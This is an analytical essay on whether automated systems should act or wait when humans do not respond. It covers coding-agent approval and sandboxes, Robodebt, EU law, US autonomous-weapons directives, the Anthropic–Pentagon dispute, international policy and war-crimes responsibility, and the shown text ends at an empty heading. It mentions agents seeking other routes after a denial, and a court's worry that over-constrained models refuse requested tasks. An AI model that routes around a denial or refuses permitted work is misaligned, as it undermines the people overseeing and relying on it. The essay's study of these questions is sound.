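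Interrupting an agent is a poor defence against a command that deletes a database in a second. It works better if the agent runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, so that it can do little damage before it is stopped. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%, but warns that the protection depends on setting up the sandbox correctly.

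Another option is to ask fewer but better questions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, but only 3% of individual actions. Many who rejected a plan probably wanted a different feature rather than a safer one, but they were at least reading the plans. Refusing a single step may achieve less than it appears to, since *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a denial.

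*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often limiting users to a choice between a stream of prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely control. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What separates the good defaults from the bad

| System and default | Trigger | If the default is wrong | Time to decide | Can the affected person object? |
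|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS, acts | Very narrow | A brief, usually harmless pull-up | Seconds or less | Yes, if conscious |
| Emergency braking, acts | Narrow | A jolt, sometimes a crash from behind | Seconds or less | The driver barely, the car behind not at all |
| Robodebt, acted | Any unexplained mismatch | Refunds years later, lasting distress | Months | Often not in practice |
| Prior authorisation, withholds | Every listed drug or treatment | Delay, sometimes no treatment | Days, less in emergencies | Yes, but few appeal |
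| Coding agent in auto mode, acts | Any action the classifier allows | From an undone edit to lost data | Rarely urgent | Yes, if watching |

A narrow trigger matters most because it raises *q* above the break-even point set by the two errors. Reversibility lowers *F*. When time is short, an approval gate is useless even if the person would have approved.

An opportunity to object is essential when the designer doesn't know what the person would say or has an interest in the answer. The pilot whom Auto GCAS saves is often unable to object, but nobody minds, because there is hardly any doubt about what an unconscious pilot would want. Robodebt formally gave recipients an opportunity to object, but they needed days of work to reply to a request that the government could send with almost no effort.

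Requiring human approval isn't always better, even when a decision isn't urgent. A coding agent can usually wait for approval, but having to approve every step wears out the reviewer.

### Approval and intervention in European law

European law contains versions of both arrangements. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so in principle a person has to make these decisions.

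The exceptions are wide. A fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the result. A human therefore doesn't have to approve the decision beforehand, but can veto it afterwards if the affected person asks. A European version of Robodebt authorised by its own statute might have qualified for the third exception on paper, depending on what the courts accepted as suitable safeguards.

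The SCHUFA judgment also means that token human approval does not always stop a decision from counting as automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Once Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) applies, providers will have to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to intervene, but it doesn't generally specify what must happen if they stay silent. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, however, two people must normally confirm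 a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions for policing and border control.

The power to stop the system would have done little to help Robodebt's recipients, since the officials who held it wanted the scheme to continue. Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person whom a decision affects, while Article 14 of the AI Act mainly helps the people who run a system to oversee it. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a European targeting system built only for war. If a company also sells the same software for civil use, the Act covers that use.

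## What do national policies require now?

The EU's AI Act excludes systems built only for war, so whether a person has to approve an attack depends mostly on each country's defence policy. The most detailed public policy is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It took effect in January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that it did not radically alter the earlier policy and kept many of its weaknesses, but several smaller changes affect what a weapon may do when nobody responds.

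The directive covers armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including guided munitions that can select targets. It excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. Software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, therefore seems to fall outside the directive unless the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon. If it does fall outside, the directive set no standard for the reviews that preceded the strike on the school in Minab.

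### Three kinds of weapon

Under the directive, a *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage targets without further operator input once someone has activated it. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon system that lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

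| Category | Who selects the target | If the operator gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | The weapon attacks nothing new, but may go on to attack targets already selected |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | The weapon attacks |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | The weapon attacks, and nobody may be watching |

The categories depend on who selects the target rather than who approves the shot. A semi-autonomous weapon withholds by default when selecting targets, but it may time its own shots, so it acts by default when firing. Suppose an operator marks four tanks at noon and the weapon waits until half past for a clear shot. The weapon will fire even if the operator has stopped paying attention by then.

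A "specific target group" means particular objects, such as one formation of tanks or one flotilla, and not a type of target, such as every tank of a given model. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this definition the most significant clarification in the new text. The definition settles the earlier example of a commander who sends a weapon over the sea for six hours to find and attack ships of a certain type. Because the commander has chosen only the type and the weapon selects which ships to attack, the weapon is autonomous even though a human approved the launch.

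The definition is less helpful when software proposes the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may find potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention and rank them, as long as the operator keeps control over which ones to select. The definition sets no minimum time for that decision and doesn't require the operator to see any particular evidence. Under it, an officer who accepted a proposal every 20 seconds would arguably still be selecting the targets.

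### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires all of these weapons to be designed so that their commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not use the words "in the loop" or require a person to approve each attack. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the directive also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

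The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that human judgment in this sense means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. On this reading, a commander who studies a stretch of sea, decides that no civilian ships are there and activates an autonomous weapon has exercised judgment before the weapon finds anything. The Congressional Research Service (2023) says that what counts as appropriate can also vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the situation, and even between functions of a single weapon.

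This flexibility is justified because a rule requiring approval for every shot would leave a ship unable to defend itself against a sea-skimming missile. But the standard is hard to fail. One official could call an eight-second veto window appropriate, another could call it a formality, and the text would not show who was right.

The more specific requirements may help operators more. The controls must clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and must give feedback on the system's status. A display that met these requirements might have reminded the tactical director in 2003 that the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, and so prevented the death of the F/A-18's pilot.

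The directive also addresses the trade-off between the two errors. It requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but a sentence added in 2023 defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". In the cost model's terms, *M* is greater than zero. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, although it makes a Pentagon under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

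### Limits of time and place

One clause sets a default to withhold. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing".

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to attack radars within a 20 km by 20 km square for two hours. If the drone has found a radar but hasn't attacked it when the time runs out, it must break off or request human input. If nobody responds, it may not continue. Before the deadline, though, it can attack one radar after another inside the square without requesting input.

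The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes from the new wording that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the requirement became softer in another way, because testing once had to "ensure" this behaviour and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" in it.

The protection the clause gives depends on the size of the box, and the directive sets no maximum. Doubling both the sides of a square box and the patrol time gives the drone about eight times the opportunity to mistake something else for a radar. The clause doesn't protect against such mistakes inside the box.

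### When communications fail

The current directive has no rule for a weapon that loses contact with its operator. The phrase "communications degradation" appears only once, in a list of possible causes of failure. Designers must minimise the consequences of failures in general, but they may choose whether the weapon returns home, waits or continues attacking.

The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text drops this explicit default to withhold.

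The change matters less than it might seem. A drone that began choosing its own targets whenever its radio link failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would no longer count as semi-autonomous and would need the review for autonomous weapons. But the flat prohibition is gone, and officials can now approve such a drone after a review if they think the behaviour is justified.

Militaries may well want weapons that keep attacking after they lose contact. According to the War on the Rocks essay, the US military is preparing for combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons increasingly important. An enemy that knows a drone will stop attacking when it loses contact has a strong reason to jam the link. But jamming also leaves nobody able to supervise an operator-supervised weapon or veto its attacks, and the directive doesn't require the weapon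 to stop.

### Which weapons skip the senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to anything other than the target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. This review is itself an approval gate, because the weapon stays out of service if the officials do not respond.

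The largest exemption is for defence against sudden or massed attack. An operator-supervised weapon can skip the review if it selects and engages "materiel targets" to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks on an installation or vehicle with people in it. It must still go through testing and legal review and meet the standard of human judgment.

The exemption fits the cost model fairly well. It covers attacks that leave people too little time to approve each shot, and a massed attack raises *q*, the share of unanswered targets that are valid. However, the restriction to materiel targets protects people less than it seems to. It rules out weapons that target people directly, but a crewed aircraft still counts as materiel. The exemption would therefore cover a Patriot that automatically fired at a Tornado it had classified as an anti-radiation missile.

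According to Scharre, the 2023 version widened the exemption in two ways. A supervised weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people it defends, who under the old rule could have shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The Pentagon can also put such a weapon on an uncrewed vessel or vehicle to defend uncrewed craft without special approval. In this second case, the text omits the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack.

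That omission is hard to justify. If a missed engagement means losing a crewed ship and its sailors, *M* is high. If it means losing an empty boat, *M* is much lower, but a false engagement may still kill people. Suppose the harm from a false engagement is 20 in both cases, and *M* is 20 for the ship and 1 for the boat. The break-even value of *q* is then 0.5 for the ship and about 0.95 for the boat. The directive applies the looser condition to the boat, which has the weaker case for acting by default.

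The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text listed three officials who could request a waiver, joined by "and". The new text uses "or", so Scharre thinks any one of them can now request one alone.

### A revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what American forces fire at. The new edition is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy and described it in an article that NDTV carried in June.

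A new chapter on the future describes today's arrangement as "human in the loop", in which a human initiates actions. It forecasts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Under the silence test, an AI that initiates an action while a human monitors it acts by default. It is unclear from these quotations whether the person monitoring can stop the action or only watch.

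The doctrine also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area, whatever automated tool they use.

A Pentagon official, asked about the document, said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But it is hard to reconcile with weapons such as Phalanx, which selects and engages threats in automatic mode, unless the official did not count its older, rule-based software as AI. The phrase "critical operational decisions" is also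 vague, since it could mean every attack or only the decision to activate a weapon.

Doctrine guides how forces operate but does not repeal a directive. A new weapon built to attack on its own initiative would still need the senior review unless an exemption applied.

### The directive's missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterward. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing the changes, given how it handled the targeting doctrine.

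The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. There is still no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

The memorandum gives little detail about the new directive. The updated directive must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit a policy of faster adoption with fewer unnecessary barriers. The memorandum does not require human approval of attacks. It does require AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This definition describes supervision, so a weapon with a veto window would meet it, and one that operators could correct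 only after its first mistake might too.

The memorandum also rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance. The framework that accompanied the 2024 memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop in actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The rescission seems to have ended that prohibition. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal the separate statement Congress passed on positive human action in nuclear decisions.

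### The defence bill and a new command

Congress could settle some of this by law, but the best-known provision on autonomy in the defence bill for fiscal 2027 concerns military organisation. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October, only the Senate text contained the provision. The drafts that would force the release of the Minab report are part of the same year's defence legislation.

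On 30 September, without waiting for the bill, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work to begin on an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to start operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to nominate its commander by 7 January. According to their memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not legislate.

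A new command changes who buys and runs autonomous weapons, but does not by itself determine whether they wait for approval. It may still create pressure to change the rules. The Army's plan under the same project calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028. If that means offensive weapons that choose their own targets, each would need the three officials' consent twice, unless the updated directive shortens the process or someone obtains a waiver.

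### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is partly about who may set a weapon's limits. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account of how it began. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped all but two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

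Anthropic holds that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The second claim would require a human to approve every attack, but the first, taken alone, might allow a weapon that fires unless an operator vetoes it.

The Pentagon holds that commanders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how to use a tool. After Anthropic lost in court, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Officials had also argued that the company's limits could make a military operation fail.

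On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the designations by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down unexpectedly during important operations, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to restrictions in Claude that had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

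In the cost model's terms, the court was concerned with missed engagements and Anthropic with false ones. To a commander, a refusal built into the AI model is also a default to withhold that no officer chose or can switch off during an attack. That objection is strongest when the refusal is unexpected. If planners knew about the limit beforehand, they could use a different system for the task, although they would still have to find one that was good enough.

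Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage and did not mean it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat.

The case is not over. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, had struck down the parallel designation under the other law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In October Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,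 predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court decided whether a human must approve an attack. The Washington ruling concerns what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, yet it rejected a contract that ruled out fully autonomous weapons. These positions are compatible because the Pentagon can follow a practice today without letting a company make it permanent, and it expects in its own doctrine that the practice will change.

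### Britain and NATO

British policy is close to the American standard but puts more weight on human involvement. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls it unacceptable for AI-enabled weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by supervising the system in real time or by setting limits on it beforehand. A British commander could therefore comply by defining an area, a time and a type of target, then letting the weapon operate within those limits. The government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but it has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon.

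JSP 936, a directive the ministry published in November 2024, turns the paper's ethical principles into procedures for every kind of defence AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks, riskier projects go to more senior officials for approval, and each part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI. Like the American review, the directive requires approval for each project but not for each attack.

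NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021. The one on governability calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An off switch satisfies the second part. The alliance lets its members decide what interaction is appropriate, so a member that wanted human approval for every attack and one that wanted only a veto could both accept the text.

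### China and Russia

In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China divided these weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, carries out its whole task without human intervention or control, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control, which includes people's ability to suspend it at any time.

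The usual reading of China's position is that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. On that reading, very few weapons are unacceptable, because a working stop button is enough to exclude a weapon from the category. A weapon that attacks by default unless an operator vetoes the attack could be acceptable in China's terms if it also complied with the law of war.

In its papers for the same talks, Russia describes human control as an important limit on these weapons but leaves the form of that control to each state. It also says that a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change a weapon's mode or switch it off. The second option is unusual, and it means a weapon could meet the standard with only a machine, and no person, supervising it.

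None of the policies described here requires a person to approve every conventional attack. These policy statements are weak evidence of what armed forces do. A government may adopt a strict-sounding position because it gives up little by doing so, or a loose one to keep its options open. Neither China nor Russia has published anything as detailed as the American directive. The statements do show which defaults each government is prepared to defend in public.

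| Policy | What it asks for | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, nuclear weapons | Approval | No launch without positive human action |
| United States, defence against urgent or massed attack | Supervision is enough | The weapon may fire |
| United States, other weapons | Depends on context, with senior review of most autonomous weapons | Depends on the approved design, but the weapon must stop or ask at the limits of time and area |
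| United Kingdom | Depends on context | The weapon may act within limits that people set beforehand |
| NATO principles | Depends on context, with a means of switching the system off | Left to each member |
| China | Supervision is enough | The weapon may act if people can suspend it at any time |
| Russia | Left to each state | The weapon may act if a person or a higher-level system can switch it off |

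## What does the law presume in doubt, and who answers when nobody intervenes?

Governments can choose either default in their own policies, but their forces must also obey the law of armed conflict. Its most detailed rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Several of these rules set a default for cases of doubt, but none settles what a weapon should do when its operator does not respond.

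### Presumed civilian

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools. If an attacker doubts whether such an object is contributing to the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. This presumption doesn't apply to tanks or missiles, which have no normal civilian use.

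Article 57 also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. For example, if reviewers spend longer on each proposed target, the same staff can process fewer targets. An army may count that as a disadvantage, but it still has to weigh the slower pace against the civilians it would save.

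Wolf also argues that the duty covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian. Planners decide which groups are lawful targets, how to recognise their members, and which features software will look for. Staff then classify each person and later locate those classified as targets. Approval at the end is only one precaution. If engineers chose features that many civilians share, an army could breach the duty even though a person approved every attack.

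The presumptions also protect people only when the attacker has a doubt. Article 52's presumption covers schools, but the staff who approved the strike in Minab apparently believed the label in their database. Automation bias can have the same effect, because a reviewer who trusts the software feels no doubt. The duty to verify is more useful in such cases because it requires people to look for evidence even when they feel sure.

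### How much doubt is enough?

The Protocol sets no threshold for doubt. If the slightest doubt triggered the presumption, hardly any attack would be lawful, because identification is never certain. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after the available information has been assessed. It added that the presumption doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. In the Galić case (2003), judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the same information, could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant.

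Neither test gives a percentage, but both restrict how a commander can use the cost model. Suppose he thinks a missed engagement is four times as bad as a false one. The break-even value of *q* is then 0.2, so under the model he would attack even if almost four in five of the people targeted might be civilians. Article 50 forbids that. In effect, it sets a minimum for *q* that applies however large *M* is, although states have never agreed on the number.

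The United States has not ratified the Protocol. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to say that customary law, which binds states through their general practice, contained no presumption of civilian status. The manual was revised in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This moves American policy much closer to the Protocol, but the manual does not specify how strong the indication must be.

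*Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), 2010) reports that 169 states had agreed to be bound by Protocol I by April 2010. A few more have joined since. Britain, China and Russia are parties, while Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not. Neither the United States nor Iran had ratified it when they went to war in 2026. Customary law still applies to states that haven't joined, and the ICRC's legal casebook notes that customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in parallel with the Protocol's. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably one of these customary rules. Whether the presumptions are also customary is more contested, as the old American manual shows.

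### Does acting by default break these rules?

The case against acting by default can be set out in four steps:

1. An attacker must treat people and civilian objects as protected when in doubt.
2. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target.
3. If the operator has not answered, nobody has verified the target or resolved the doubt.
4. A weapon that attacks when its operator is silent therefore makes unlawful attacks.

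The first step is sound for states that accept the presumptions, and the second for practically everyone. But the word "feasible" limits the second step. If an officer needs thirty seconds to judge a fast missile and has twelve, she cannot feasibly check it herself, and the short deadline excuses the missing check. It does not excuse her commander from checking the shipping lanes and air routes hours earlier, when there was still time, before switching the ship's defences to automatic.

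The third step is the weakest because the presumptions concern the target, not whether the operator responds. An object flying just above the sea at 900 metres per second is almost certainly a missile, whether or not anyone is at the console. And if an officer pressed "approve" while seriously doubting what she saw, her approval would not make the attack lawful.

Defenders of acting by default reply that Article 57 binds those who plan or decide on an attack, and that nothing in the Protocol requires a person to approve each shot. A commander can limit the types of target, the area and the hours in advance. If everything the weapon could attack within those limits is very likely to be military, the commander has arguably verified the targets before the weapon finds them.

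The reply depends partly on what counts as one attack. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle whether a weapon that patrols for six hours and sinks four ships has carried out one attack or four. If it is one, the commander could verify the target group at launch. If it is four, someone had to do everything feasible to verify each ship, and the commander did not know which ships they would be. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) says that operators of autonomous weapons in general may not know precisely what a weapon will strike, or when and where. A single check becomes less convincing as the patrol gets longer and the traffic more varied.

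The duty to cancel an attack depends on a mistake becoming apparent, which may never happen if nobody is watching. It would be perverse if a commander could escape the duty by leaving the console empty. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, which supports a duty to keep watch where that is feasible. A veto window lets the person on watch stop a bad attack, but they cannot stop a weapon that nobody can recall, even if an officer approved its launch.

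The reply is strongest for a ship defending itself against missiles in open water, because missiles have no civilian use and there is no time for a careful human check. The critics have a stronger case when the target is a person in a town. A fighter may surrender or be wounded an hour after the commander sets the limits, after which attacking them is unlawful. A building may also change use. Military vehicles fall between these cases, since an armoured column in a desert is much easier to verify in advance than pickup trucks on a public road.

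A weapons control status does not suspend these rules. Even at weapons free, a crew must hold fire if it has serious doubts about whether an aircraft is civilian. If software fires at everything the status permits, somebody would have to build the presumption of civilian status into its targeting conditions before it is used.

### The treaty talks after November 2026

Many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons and have been discussing one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report contains elements for a possible instrument but leaves that instrument's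 legal form open.

The convention's 128 parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for a review conference, which they hold every five years. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups urged them to adopt a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without adopting that mandate. Instead, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

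The parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most of them want. The Ukrainian outlet Livyi Bereh, in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), relays a Guardian report that Russia obstructed stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules. More than 100 states favoured a treaty. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but a vote there does not bind the convention's parties. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called the mandate a missed opportunity.

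Even the committee's proposal would not require approval for every attack. The committee wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions in its 2021 recommendations included limits on targets, area and duration, and supervision that lets a person intervene in time. A ship could therefore still fire on missiles by default, but a person would have to choose the target in any attack aimed at people.

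### An approval is an act and a missed veto is an omission

Suppose a ship has shot down an airliner, and investigators want to know who was responsible. If the ship had an approval gate, the log records which officer approved the launch and when. Investigators can then ask what that officer saw and whether a reasonable officer would have approved it.

If the ship had a veto window, the log may contain no human input. The investigators have to establish that an officer was at the console, that the warning reached her, that she had time to understand it and that the stop control worked. They also have to find out whether she decided not to intervene.

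An omission is usually punishable only if the person had a duty to act. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to suppress breaches that result from a failure to act "when under a duty to do so". An officer who stays silent may therefore breach a duty if her orders require her to stop any launch at an aircraft she cannot identify. If her orders only permit her to intervene, it is much harder to show that she did anything wrong.

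War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and courts have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough. An officer who looked away for ten seconds and missed the chance to veto a strike was probably careless at most, which is a matter for military discipline. Discipline can be severe when the duty is clear. The captain of the USS Stark lost his career after his crew failed to defend the ship. But people tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, a tendency called omission bias, so an officer who carelessly approved a strike might be treated differently from one who was equally careless in failing to veto it.

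### Who answers for the default?

The doctrine of *command responsibility* makes superiors answerable for some crimes they did not order. Under Article 86, a superior is responsible if he knew, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The doctrine fits automatic weapons badly because a weapon cannot commit a crime, and if the operator's failure to veto was not a crime either, the superior had no crime to prevent.

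It is simpler to treat the commander's choice of automatic mode as his own act. By ordering it, he decides that attacks will follow unless someone stops them, so he must answer under Article 57 for the area, the hours and the target conditions. His order is also dated and signed, so it is easier to prove than an operator's failure to intervene. A default to act therefore shifts much of the responsibility from the operator to the people who chose the default and set its limits.

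Some philosophers doubt that this is enough. In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* that arises when a learning machine behaves in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict or control. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If the programmer could not foresee an attack and the commander could not control it, blaming either seems unfair, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.

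The argument is strong for behaviour that was unforeseeable, but the consequences of choosing a default are usually foreseeable. A commander who lets a weapon fire when nobody responds knows that some of its classifications will be wrong, even if he can't predict which. The state is also responsible under Article 91 for everything that members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation without proof that any individual was guilty. That closes the gap for victims who seek compensation, but not for those who want someone punished.

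The opposite injustice is to blame an operator who had no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The officer at the console takes the blame, which protects the designers and commanders who left her with eight seconds and one source of information. An approval gate makes it especially easy to blame the operator because every approved action has a named person who approved it.

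### How much does the operator contribute?

Douer and Meyer designed the ResQu model to measure how much of an outcome is due to the operator rather than the machine. It uses *entropy*, written H, a measure of uncertainty. Let Y be the machine's classifications and Z what finally happens, such as an attack or no attack. For their example of a weapon with an operator, the human share is

H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

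The denominator measures how uncertain the outcome is to an observer who knows nothing about the particular case. The numerator measures how uncertain it remains once the observer knows the machine's classification. The share is 0 if the classification always determines the outcome and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose software classifies half of the objects it detects as targets, and the army never attacks the rest. An officer who approves every proposed attack has a share of zero, because anyone who knew the classifications could predict every attack. If she refused one in ten, her share would be about 24%.

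The score measures her influence, not the quality of her work. She would also get 24% if she refused one proposal in ten at random. An officer who carefully checked a hundred sound proposals and refused none would score zero, as would one who never looked at them.

Suppose an officer approves every proposal she answers but leaves a random tenth unanswered. With an approval gate, the unanswered proposals lapse, and the formula again gives 24%. With a veto window, those attacks go ahead, and the formula gives zero. She behaved identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the default. Douer and Meyer found that the two arrangements can produce the same score, but their model leaves out time, so it doesn't cover cases where a person runs out of time to answer.

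The model also shows how a conscientious operator can contribute little. In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, the operator makes the final decision on every attack. Yet if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects, the operator's contribution falls below 20%, because a rational operator mostly follows the machine. If the two are equally good, the operator's contribution is between 40% and 60% when both are accurate, and between 60% and 80% when both are poor. These figures assume that the operator has independent information and knows how reliable the machine is.

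### The milk containers

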